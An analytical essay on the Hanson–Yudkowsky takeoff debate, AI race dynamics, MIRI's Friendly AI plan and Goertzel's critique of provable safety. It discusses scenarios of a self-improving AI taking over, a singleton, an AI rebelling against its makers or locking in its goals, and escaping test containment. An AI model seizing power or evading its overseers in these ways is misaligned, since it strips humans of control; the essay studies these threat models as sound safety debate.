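Suppose *c* is 0.5 a year. If the leader's own growth rate is higher than the follower's by 0.1 a year, the follower ends up at 83% of the leader's level and the race stays close. If the difference is 100 a year, which without copying would double the leader's advantage every two and a half days, the follower ends up at about 0.5%. Hanson in effect argued that *c* is large compared with *r* − *s*, while Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would make *r* − *s* enormous and that *c* would be close to zero.

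Hanson's growth forecast makes his own position harder to defend. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a project with a six-month lead is about 2% ahead. The same lead is a factor of 64 if ability doubles every month, and 67 million if it doubles every week. For the race to stay close, copying and trade would have to speed up almost as much as everything else. That is possible, since software can be copied in seconds, but negotiating contracts and building factories takes longer.

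### Tested and untested concepts

Much of the disagreement was about how to reason about something that has never happened. In a post called "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued for relying on concepts that have already worked well where there is plenty of evidence. Someone who explains the empty regions of the distant universe by a new kind of matter, for example, should first look for that matter close to home. It is very easy to invent a concept that fits one remote event, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky had done this with "recursion" and "optimisation".

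Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have let someone predict what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So there can be events that no tested concept is good enough to predict, but this doesn't make an untested concept any more likely to be right.

The next day Yudkowsky raised a better objection, which was that history can "verify" several concepts at once, so a good fit with the past doesn't show which of them to trust. He had looked up some of the work by growth economists on where new ideas come from. In one kind of model, people find new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. With *N* old ideas there are then

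*N*! / (3! × (*N* − 3)!)

combinations to try. That is 161,700 for 100 ideas and about 1.3 million for 200, so the economists concluded that the world would run short of people to explore ideas long before it ran short of ideas. Yudkowsky complained that this was an economist trying to solve the whole problem of AI in five seconds. He was right that it explains very little about how anyone thinks of anything. Still, a shortage of explorers is exactly what an AI that can copy itself would relieve, so the model isn't as unhelpful to him as he suggested.

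He had explained his method two weeks earlier. An engineer can calculate the path of a moon rocket that has never flown, because engineers understand well how every part behaves. For familiar kinds of project, where people are often optimistic, it is safer to look at how similar projects turned out. When something is new and its causes have changed, he thought the best anyone can do is trace those causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence is very one-sided. For example, if engineers could think a million times faster, technology ought to advance faster.

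This is sensible, and the example is hard to dispute. But Yudkowsky didn't follow the method when he argued that the gains would stay with one machine. His main evidence was that AI programs in 2008 didn't share what they had learned, and he said it was up to Hanson to show why this would change. He was extrapolating from the present, which he had criticised others for doing. Hanson at least had a reason to expect a change, because other technologies had converged as they matured.

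### What the institute's plan needed

The institute's plan to build Friendly AI itself made much more sense if Yudkowsky was right that one project would pull ahead. In such a local takeoff, the goals of the first machine to get far enough ahead would determine what happens to everyone. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he wrote that a good future would take "careful crafting of the first superintelligence". A small group that built this machine could succeed without persuading anybody else.

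In a distributed takeoff, the same group would own one good AI among many. Other firms would have systems of similar ability and would not have to use the institute's design. The theory of Friendliness might still be valuable, but mainly if other developers adopted it, which is a reason to publish it and work with them.

The plan also depended on AGI requiring few resources. A handful of brilliant people might be enough if intelligence is mostly a few deep insights, but if it is mostly accumulated content, no nonprofit with a budget of $500,000 could collect enough of it. Yudkowsky suspected that the right program could think about as well as a human on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. He called this a very rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

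Even so, his view of takeoff was bad news for the institute. He described three scenarios. In what he called the major nightmare scenario, programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a crude but very fast mind, which improves itself until it understands AI theory, and then its intelligence explodes. In a slower version, which he thought less likely, they build a mind that can't improve itself much, and keep improving it by hand. In the third, programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence build an AI that makes only changes it can prove to be safe, or at least not catastrophic. He saw no other way to get a Friendly AI. This AI's insight would speed up its progress, but having to check every change would slow it down.

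A careful team would therefore have to finish the most demanding of these designs before anyone built the easiest by accident. In a local takeoff, finishing second would be worthless, which is discouraging for the team with the harder task.

### The sequels of 2011 and 2013

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky joked that the Singularity Institute was really the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosion". They discussed a scenario in which a brain in a box in a basement discovers how to improve itself and outgrows the world.

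By then the argument was largely about content and architecture. Yudkowsky argued that humans had outcompeted some species that had been surviving for millions of years longer, because humans had a better kind of brain. Hanson imagined a group of humans whose brain architecture had been improved a little, left in a forest with none of the knowledge of civilisation. He thought that ordinary people, with everything their societies had accumulated, would still outcompete them.

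Both comparisons are plausible because they vary different things. Humans and chimpanzees differ greatly in architecture, while the people in Hanson's forest example differ little in architecture but hugely in knowledge. An early AGI would not match either case very well, because it might have a strange new architecture and, unlike the people in the forest, it could gain knowledge by reading.

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten important insights separated the AI of 2011 from a takeoff, and perhaps only one or two crucial ones. In a post after the debate, Hanson wrote that powerful insights into architecture were quite rare, and that older researchers tended to see new designs as rearrangements of old ones. He thought AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". One of his examples was Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions at a television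 quiz by combining many small contributions. He had also become less sure of Cyc, and acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or put it in the wrong format.

Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly answered the demand for something more exact. He described the main unknown as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a system gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its curves for this return and say which ones the historical record had already ruled out. This was an improvement on asking whether an AI was more like a mouse or a hominid, and it gave economists something they could analyze.

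He still thought that better algorithms would matter more than greater size or speed during an intelligence explosion, and that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains was in their algorithms. He said only that he couldn't rule out a large agency developing AI on huge amounts of hardware. He partly conceded the point about sharing, noting that the developers of chess programs had benefited from one another's techniques.

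### What the record since then supports

Large amounts of computing power have turned out to be essential. A turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. (A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights.) Its developers ran it on graphics processors, which let them make it much larger than would otherwise have been practical and still train it in about a week. For years afterwards, the computing power behind the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months. That looks much more like old methods applied at a larger scale than like a mind running on a 1996 desktop.

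Yudkowsky has since told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the reliance on huge computers comes from the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and isn't a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, because nobody can rule out an efficient algorithm. But the institute's own researchers would have had to find that algorithm despite sharing those limitations, so his explanation doesn't support its plan.

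Hanson was also largely right about shared designs. The variety of architectures that Yudkowsky saw at conferences has largely given way to neural networks, and to a great extent to one type, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with language, images and speech at once, and competitors can read about the improvement and use it. Engineers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and adapt it to another, or connect a language model to a network that processes images.

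It is less clear who was right about whether two AIs can directly exchange what they have learned. Engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but usually only if both began as copies of the same partly trained network. This doesn't work for models that different companies have trained separately, and developers mostly train new models from scratch. Yudkowsky's point about the apple is therefore still partly right. However, a developer can train a model on the answers of another company's model without any access to that model's internal concepts. This kind of copying matters at least as much as direct exchange for whether rivals can catch up.

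Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, which none of the leading AI systems needed. He was also right that programs would come before emulations, though he and Hanson had both been very unsure about the dates. Today's large language models are much closer to his picture of one system that can do many kinds of work than to the many narrow specialists he attributed to Hanson.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both have some claim to be right about content. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an AI with a good architecture can discard centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly without much content. Go is an unusually favourable case, since the rules are simple and a program can play against itself any number of times.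 Language models became far more general by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. But they absorbed it with a general learning method, whereas Lenat had thought people would need to type in the facts.

It is harder to say whether progress took a few big insights or many small ones, because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had said in advance how to count them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in about a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. But someone could also describe most of the path to GPT-4 as the transformer plus a lot of computing power, which is closer to Yudkowsky's.

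Several companies in the United States and China build models of broadly similar ability, at costs no small nonprofit could pay, and no small, isolated project has pulled far ahead of them. This is the most important result for the institute's plan. The record of progress toward powerful AI so far favours Hanson's expectation of many close competitors.

Early evidence can't settle what happens later, because Yudkowsky expected the steepest part of the rise only once an AI could do AI research as well as people can. Developers already use their models to write code and help with research, so part of the feedback loop he described exists, but it still depends on people, experiments and chip factories. Those slower parts can hide how much has changed. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only twice as fast. At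 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A modest early speed-up would therefore appear whether or not a takeoff was coming.

Close competition today is also less reassuring than it seems. A gap of a few months between the leading companies is small at present rates of progress, but it would be enormous if ability started to double every week. Whether the others could still catch up would depend on how much they could copy in that time, and on whether the leader was still publishing or selling anything to copy.

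## Would a team that aims to win outright endanger everyone else?

If one project might pull far enough ahead to decide everyone's future, other people have reason to fear it long before it succeeds. They can't be sure of its intentions, and they would suffer from its mistakes. Hanson raised this objection in late November 2008, while he and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether a local takeoff was likely.

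### Treating a technology as a war

Yudkowsky described a country that is one day ahead in developing emulations. If it already has advanced nanotechnology, its emulated researchers might think a million times faster than humans within hours. The country could share the method, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick for running emulations even faster. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project in private hands.

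Hanson answered on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with the exchange that followed. New technologies make some people richer than others and leave a few worse off, so anyone can describe a new technology as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war in which the enemy will accept nothing short of complete victory. People who believe they are in a total war refuse to cooperate, tolerate little dissent or luxury on their own side, and put everything into growing and fighting. Hanson wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

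In a total tech war, each side tries to get some invention first and shares none of it. Both sides lose the benefits of ordinary commerce, in which the way winners spend their gains rarely does others much harm. Hanson wanted firms that developed emulations to seek profits and depend on one another, each doing so because it expected the others to do the same. He accepted that good evidence of a powerful rival's warlike plans might force a group to respond in kind. But he thought talk about such plans was weak evidence, and that careless talk could start the war. He also thought people were too ready to see such races. Governments had wasted a great deal of money trying to win them, and had overestimated both the advantage of coming first and the harm of letting someone else lead.

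Yudkowsky objected to the phrase as inflammatory. He called these scenarios "winner take all" and said they need not involve any fighting. He also argued that the effect of people's expectations depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody comes to dominate, even when rivals share nothing. If it is somewhat steeper, one participant can win through compound growth, but only if the others don't share what they know. If progress comes in sudden jumps, someone may make a discovery that lets them take over, even if everyone had shared everything they knew until then. Expectations can create a winner only in the middle case. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there, but that AI progress came in sudden jumps.

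### Is a singleton a bad thing?

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky distinguished having the power to rule from using it. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the option of becoming a singleton. He argued that an AI with no concern for humans would take that option because it would gain more from taking over the universe (1,000 units in his illustration) than from sharing and trading (10 units). But a Friendly AI, as he had already told Hanson, could have the same option without abusing it.

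A singleton could also be something other than a machine or a dictator, such as a world federation with its own army or a kind of galactic operating system that an 80% majority of the population could control. Yudkowsky found a future without any singleton abhorrent because many independent powers would spend vast resources on defending themselves and race to seize the rest of the universe, and nobody could stop the owner of a distant computer from torturing the minds running on it.

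This is a good argument for some rules that apply everywhere, but it supports a constitution that people have voted for at least as well as it supports an AI built by a small private team. Yudkowsky said that if no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he would try for a constitutional system among emulations, with control by majority vote.

Hanson agreed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose what sort to have, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. He said that if a project told the world its AI would take over, that sounded to him like a declaration of total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he was writing a computer program, that someone fighting a total war should at least stab somebody, and that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket.

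Hanson answered by comparing such a project to a person stepping on an ant. The person may not be trying very hard, but an ant that understood what was happening might well call it total war. If the person had announced the plan beforehand and badly underestimated the ant, he could get hurt. So if AIs can't easily take over, projects that say theirs will could cause serious, needless conflict.

The objection applies even to a team with good motives. If the institute was wrong about takeoff, announcing its ambition could provoke people without giving it a decisive advantage, and people had even more reason to stop it if it was right. The institute was too small to frighten any government, but it would have lost that protection as the project began to succeed.

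In "Not Taking Over the World", posted in mid-December, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring that makes whoever grabs it invincible. If they couldn't make a deal and someone else was about to take the ring, he would grab it himself, provided he thought he would use it better. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him first. Yudkowsky said the ring was already in Hanson's hand and asked again what he would do. Hanson said he would look for advice and make no sudden moves.

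Hanson approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans, and objected only that people who overestimated the chance of needing them would neglect other problems. He had also agreed, in a post called "Stuck In Throat", that if nobody could prevent other people's attempts, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a friendly AI. Much of the disagreement about legitimacy therefore came from disagreement about takeoff. But his ring example shows why good intentions don't make the situation safe, since all twelve people will reach for the ring if each thinks he would rule a little better than his neighbour.

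### Friendly projects and friendly products

Hanson's "Friendly Projects vs. Products" (5 December) begins with a board game called Imperial. Players act as bankers in what looks like a game about nations fighting the First World War. A banker whose country is under threat can fight the attacker or buy control of it.

Hanson used the term "project friendliness" for the question of how the winners of a race will treat the losers. He thought the inequality between them would usually be tolerable. Where it wasn't, projects could merge, share information or buy shares in each other. If two companies compete for a $100 billion prize and each owns 40% of the other, the winner's other shareholders get $60 billion and the loser gets $40 billion. The difference between winning and losing falls from $100 billion to $20 billion, so both companies have less reason to take risks.

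But shares are valuable only if the winner still has to honour contracts, and nobody could force a singleton to pay a dividend. Hanson's remedy therefore works best in the distributed takeoff he expected. In a local takeoff, the losers would need a way to get their claims built into the machine's goals and to check that the winner had done it.

"Product friendliness" is about whether the new creatures will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Yudkowsky said "without the tiniest trace of hesitation" that this was his main concern. Developers have strong reasons of their own to avoid a rebellion, so Hanson thought the most likely cause would be people overestimating their control over their creatures. He blamed the most overconfident project leaders. If every leader understood the danger, they would isolate their systems, test their values and slow down enough to follow their progress.

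The average leader's caution doesn't help much with this problem. If 20 projects each have an independent 5% chance of having a reckless leader, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does.

Hanson suggested that institutions such as prediction markets might help. In these markets people bet on future events, and the prices reflect the bettors' collective beliefs. An overconfident leader could see from a price that few people shared his confidence. Because nobody could collect on a bet that an AI would kill everyone, the bets would have to be on something people could check beforehand, such as whether a system passes an outside test.

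Yudkowsky agreed that reckless leaders were a problem, but he thought caution alone would not save anyone. In his view, even well-meaning developers were helpless without new mathematics for getting the AI's goals exactly right and keeping them fixed. He didn't trust tests, because the AI would later operate in conditions unlike the test conditions.

Hanson asked why tests near the human level would reveal nothing about the machine's later values. He also asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince other developers that the problem was so hard, since they would then help to solve it and wait until it was solved. He added that avoiding standard credentials, as Yudkowsky did, was about the worst way to convince a wide audience.

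Yudkowsky said that knowing why testing wasn't a solution set him apart from dangerously overconfident leaders. He may have been right, but an overconfident leader would also have believed he was an exception, so outsiders needed evidence of the team's judgement other than its own opinion.

### Would humanity have agreed?

The institute responded to the fear that its team would impose its own wishes on the world by proposing that the AI follow coherent extrapolated volition, so that its goals would come from the wishes of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky argued that this would also make conflict between well-meaning projects less likely. A project that wants to build libertarianism into its AI and one that wants to build in social democracy have a reason to fight, but they could cooperate if both left the choice to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

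If the design worked, having the AI act on people's extrapolated wishes would address the fear that the team would enrich itself or enforce its politics, but not the complaint about consent. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking can't justify it by proving that the patient would have agreed. Under the institute's plan, nobody outside the team would have voted on whose wishes counted, how to extrapolate them, what to do when they conflicted or when to switch the machine on. Everyone would also have borne the risk that the AI would fail to follow those wishes, in which case the design wouldn't protect them.

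*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, makes a similar complaint. Its writer, who had argued against the plan since 2004, says that most people would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group to carry it out if they had known about it. The post compares this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal against building superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

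A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, partly playing devil's advocate, defended the plan as very bad but possibly better than the alternatives. The commenter argued that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, an international project would also expose the public to risks it hadn't accepted and could give a few people enormous power. If that project waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would finish first.

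Necessity can excuse a lack of consent, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. But the institute had years to ask people, even if it had no obvious way to ask everyone. The excuse also depends on the prediction that someone else would build the machine, and the institute's own activity could make that more likely. According to the post, Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The post concludes that the plan predictably inspired others to join the race.

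The commenter blames the publicity more than the plan. DeepMind's founders probably thought the institute would never build anything powerful, and they chose a very different technical approach, so they were hardly trying to beat it. This seems right. Hanson worried that fear would push rivals into a race, but the idea of superhuman AI could also attract people who weren't afraid.

### A model of the race

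*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how careful rival teams would be if the first AI were decisive. MIRI notes that Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there, so the institute's own staff took the problem seriously.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

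A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance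 when

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

Two teams with µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1 choose a safety level of *s* = ½, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to ⅕ and the risk rises to 80%. With only two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose total safety and the risk disappears.

When the teams know everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough to discourage the runner-up. If it is ahead by 0.3, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level 0.3 lower to overtake it. Winning would then be worth *s* − 0.3 to the runner-up, and losing would be worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. If *e* is 1, the runner-up stops trying only when *s* is 0.3 or less, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety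 level of 0.6.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. An exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

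The effect of information is more surprising, because complete ignorance is always safest. This complicates Hanson's advice to share information. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technologies to build trust and reduce enmity, but telling rivals how close a team is to finishing can make everyone more reckless.

The model also reveals a gap in Yudkowsky's answer to "Total Tech Wars". He had argued that expectations can create a winner only when whether there is a winner depends on sharing. The model always has a winner, but halving the enmity between two teams can still reduce the risk from 50% to zero. How rivals see each other can therefore matter a great deal even if the technology itself makes the race winner-take-all.

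The institute's plan is closest to a case the paper doesn't cover, in which one team commits itself to total safety, but the paper's assumptions can be applied to it. Suppose there is one rival, µ and *e* are both 1, neither team knows either team's capability, and the rival believes the commitment. The rival's best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, which lets it win two times out of three. The chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% when both teams cut corners. This is an argument for a scrupulous team joining a race that is already under way. But a developer with no rivals would have no reason to hurry, so a careful team that turned a lone project into a race would raise the risk from zero to 12%.

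These figures are only illustrative, and the model rests on the optimistic assumption that any team can make its AGI completely safe by going slowly enough. The institute believed nobody yet knew how to make an AGI safe at any speed.

### From winning the race to stopping it

MIRI's plan changed gradually. One commenter on the 2025 post believed that around 2016 it switched from aiming for an AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes to aiming for a limited AI that would stabilise the world while people finished the theory. Another remembered discussions at MIRI about using such a system to melt all the world's GPUs, the processors used to train AI. Melting them would still have meant a small group acting against everyone else without asking.

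The organisation said in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably become a higher priority than research. According to a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, by late 2025 the organisation was working towards an international ban on AI development, perhaps followed by a programme to make humans more intelligent.

A ban would also constrain people who disagreed with it, and governments would have to enforce it. But governments could negotiate it in public, and nobody would have to trust a single team with the launch. A ban is fairly close to what Hanson suggested in December 2008, when he asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince other developers to wait.

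## Goertzel's objection to waiting for a proof of safety

Ben Goertzel was building his own AGI, and in October 2010 he explained why he wouldn't wait for someone to prove it safe.

Goertzel was defending OpenCog, a project the institute had helped to start. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished his post of 29 October, in which he says the relationship weakened after Michael Vassar took over from Tyler Emerson as leader of the Singularity Institute. The Singularity Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up the title of Director of Research.

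Goertzel wrote the post in response to comments on his blog. When he described his work on OpenCog there, many readers influenced by the institute told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone. One compared it to the Holocaust, though Goertzel doubted that this person had any direct connection with the institute. The institute had helped pay for OpenCog two years earlier.

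### The Scary Idea

Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end humanity. He agreed that AGI could wipe everyone out, and thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. What he rejected was the step from "could" to "very probably would". His reconstruction of the argument for it had four premises:

1. A random mind is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
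2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI that starts with roughly human values will probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted all four premises, but he didn't accept them.

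Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible. But he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would make a machine reluctant to crush other minds. LessWrong readers argued about this in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a thread on his post. One suggested that a clever machine would gain more from cooperating with humans for a very long time than from destroying them. Economists have shown, after all, that two traders can both benefit even if one is better at everything. Others answered that this assumes neither trader can take the other apart and build a better partner from the pieces, which a superintelligence might be able to do. In that case, the gains from trade wouldn't protect humans.

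Goertzel gave a better reply to the random-mind argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had used the argument in 2010, in a class he co-taught at Rutgers University. He told her that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, and raise it carefully.

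This answers the argument. Almost any random arrangement of steel beams would fall down, but most bridges stand because engineers know what they want and how to get it. The question is whether AGI developers also know what they want and how to get it.

Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms and seem to survive. A commenter in the thread made the good objection that drift was a smaller problem than putting the right values into a machine, which would be very hard even if they never changed afterward. The commenter added that most AGI programmers underestimated how complex those values were and settled for crude solutions. Goertzel's evidence doesn't answer this objection, because all the human cultures he had in mind consist of people with human brains, and an AGI wouldn't start with one.

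Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion on whether a takeoff without a proof would be fatal. He thought that would depend on features of the AGI that people could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

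Goertzel gave no figures, but a hypothetical example shows how high the probabilities must be for the Scary Idea to hold. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, and an unproven AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone if one happens, the risk from this route is 25%. For the risk to reach 90%, both chances would have to be about 95%.

But 25% would still be a terrible risk, so besides showing that the institute's supporters exaggerated, Goertzel needed a reason to go ahead. He joked that if avoiding AGI meant committing no Holocaust, it also meant killing his grandmother. People were dying every day, and he thought AGI could cure diseases and protect humanity from other dangerous technologies.

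One commenter in the thread put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. Even if AGI would prevent all of them, a year's delay would save more of the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2010 than would die because of it, provided the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The grandmother argument therefore works only if waiting would barely reduce that risk. Goertzel more or less believed this, since he expected other developers to carry on regardless and doubted that theory alone would solve the problem.

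### The argument nobody had written

In March 2012 Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the post still reflected his basic opinion. Michael Anissimov, who had long worked for the institute, had promised to write him a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but hadn't done it. Goertzel said the argument didn't have to be mathematical and a careful philosophical paper would do. He asked the institute to provide such a paper, give up the claim or admit that it was an intuition. He complained that when he challenged people from the institute, they often retreated to saying that the risk wasn't zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

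Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after trying to formalise the arguments. The institute was more than eleven years old by then, and its whole case for Friendliness theory rested on something close to the Scary Idea.

An argument can be sound even if nobody has written it up properly. A commenter on the dialogue offered a short version that doesn't mention random minds. It follows the usual steps from a hard takeoff to disaster, but adds a step in which the AI comes to understand its own design and makes its goals permanent.

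Goertzel would have disputed the part about fixed goals. He and Muehlhauser had discussed a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought it would have no reason to change this goal, because that would lead to fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would probably run partly on processes that aren't aimed at any explicit goal. He thought such a mind might drift away from stupid goals as it dealt with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that the institute had none for the opposite view.

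A mind that can drift away from a goal involving Mickey Mouse might also drift away from the kindness Goertzel wanted to teach it. To rely on drift, he needs some reason to think that machines will lose bad goals more easily than good ones.

### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Goertzel had a separate objection, which would matter even if the Scary Idea were true. He doubted that a provably safe AGI was possible.

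To begin with, Goertzel didn't know what "provably" meant. His best guess was that it meant proving mathematically that the AGI would be safe under assumptions that some responsible party found reasonable. He wondered whether this party would be the great majority of scientists or just the institute.

Some of the assumptions would concern physics. Mathematicians prove things about abstract computers, but real computers are physical objects, and physicists sometimes revise their theories of how those behave. Goertzel added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat it. These are good reasons not to expect certainty, but they give little reason to prefer OpenCog, which would face the same problems.

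The difficulty of defining "Friendly" is more serious. A proof that an AGI will always pursue some mathematically precise goal *G* is useless for safety if *G* isn't what people want. Goertzel thought human values were vague and always changing, and that people understand them mostly through experience and empathy rather than definitions. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition to get around this difficulty, but Goertzel considered it a great science-fiction idea that was completely infeasible. He had suggested an alternative, "coherent aggregated volition", but didn't claim it was precise or sure to work.

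Goertzel also suspected that any system that achieves high intelligence with a realistic amount of computing power has to be somewhat unpredictable. He said that neuroscience and his own design work both supported this view. However, one can often prove something about a system without being able to predict its behavior. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program will play only legal moves without knowing which moves it will play, because the rules of chess define a legal move exactly. There are no such rules for treating people well, so the problem is again one of definition.

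Goertzel allowed one possible exception, his own GOLEM, a design for a superintelligent AI that could thoroughly rewrite itself and might still keep its original goals. He believed it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public. But it needed far too much computing power to be practical, and in 2012 he didn't know whether anyone would ever be able to build it. If he was right about GOLEM, a proof that an AI's goals stay fixed may be possible in principle, and the obstacle is the computing power required, though someone would still have to choose the goals.

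The institute did have a reason to ask for so much. A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread described self-improvement as a chain in which an AI designs a successor, checks that it has the same values and hands over control. Small errors add up along such a chain. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's values, the chance that they survive 1,000 steps is only about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving them all, no more than about one step in 100,000 can go wrong. (This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody repairs them.)

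The same commenter nevertheless thought a complete proof was infeasible, because nobody had produced one for anything nearly as complicated and the proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself.

Another commenter proposed having machines find the proof. If a few dozen clever researchers could solve the problem in a few decades, then a few dozen AGIs, somewhat cleverer than people but unable to improve themselves, might do it in a year. Humans would then check the proof before anyone started a takeoff. In *Provably Safe AI*, a much later talk, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar approach, in which a person specifies what an AI tool must obey and a powerful AI writes a tool that meets the specification. He expects AI to revolutionise how we prove things about programs. That would weaken Goertzel's objection about the effort a proof requires, but a person would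 still have to write the specification.

### Build first, then study

Goertzel agreed that the ethics of AGI was a very important problem, but he wanted to approach it by experiment. Developers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study both how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and use the results to develop a theory. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing development, or building an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world and keep dangerous technologies under control.

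Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested in their 2012 paper that a Nanny AI would probably need goals that stayed the same under radical self-modification, a problem the institute itself had not solved. Goertzel thought one could make a Nanny much more intelligent than humans without designing it to rewrite itself. Muehlhauser answered that any advanced AI would want to improve itself anyway.

For anyone who believed the Scary Idea, the danger would begin much earlier, because one of the experimental systems might take off. Programmers argued about this at length in the LessWrong thread. One side pointed out that programs hardly ever work the first time. They said a developer could safely test the parts of an AI separately, but would have to run the whole system to find out whether it worked, and the AI might take off during that run. The other side found it absurd to treat testing as the dangerous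 option, and argued that people able to build an intelligent machine could surely also build a test environment to contain it.

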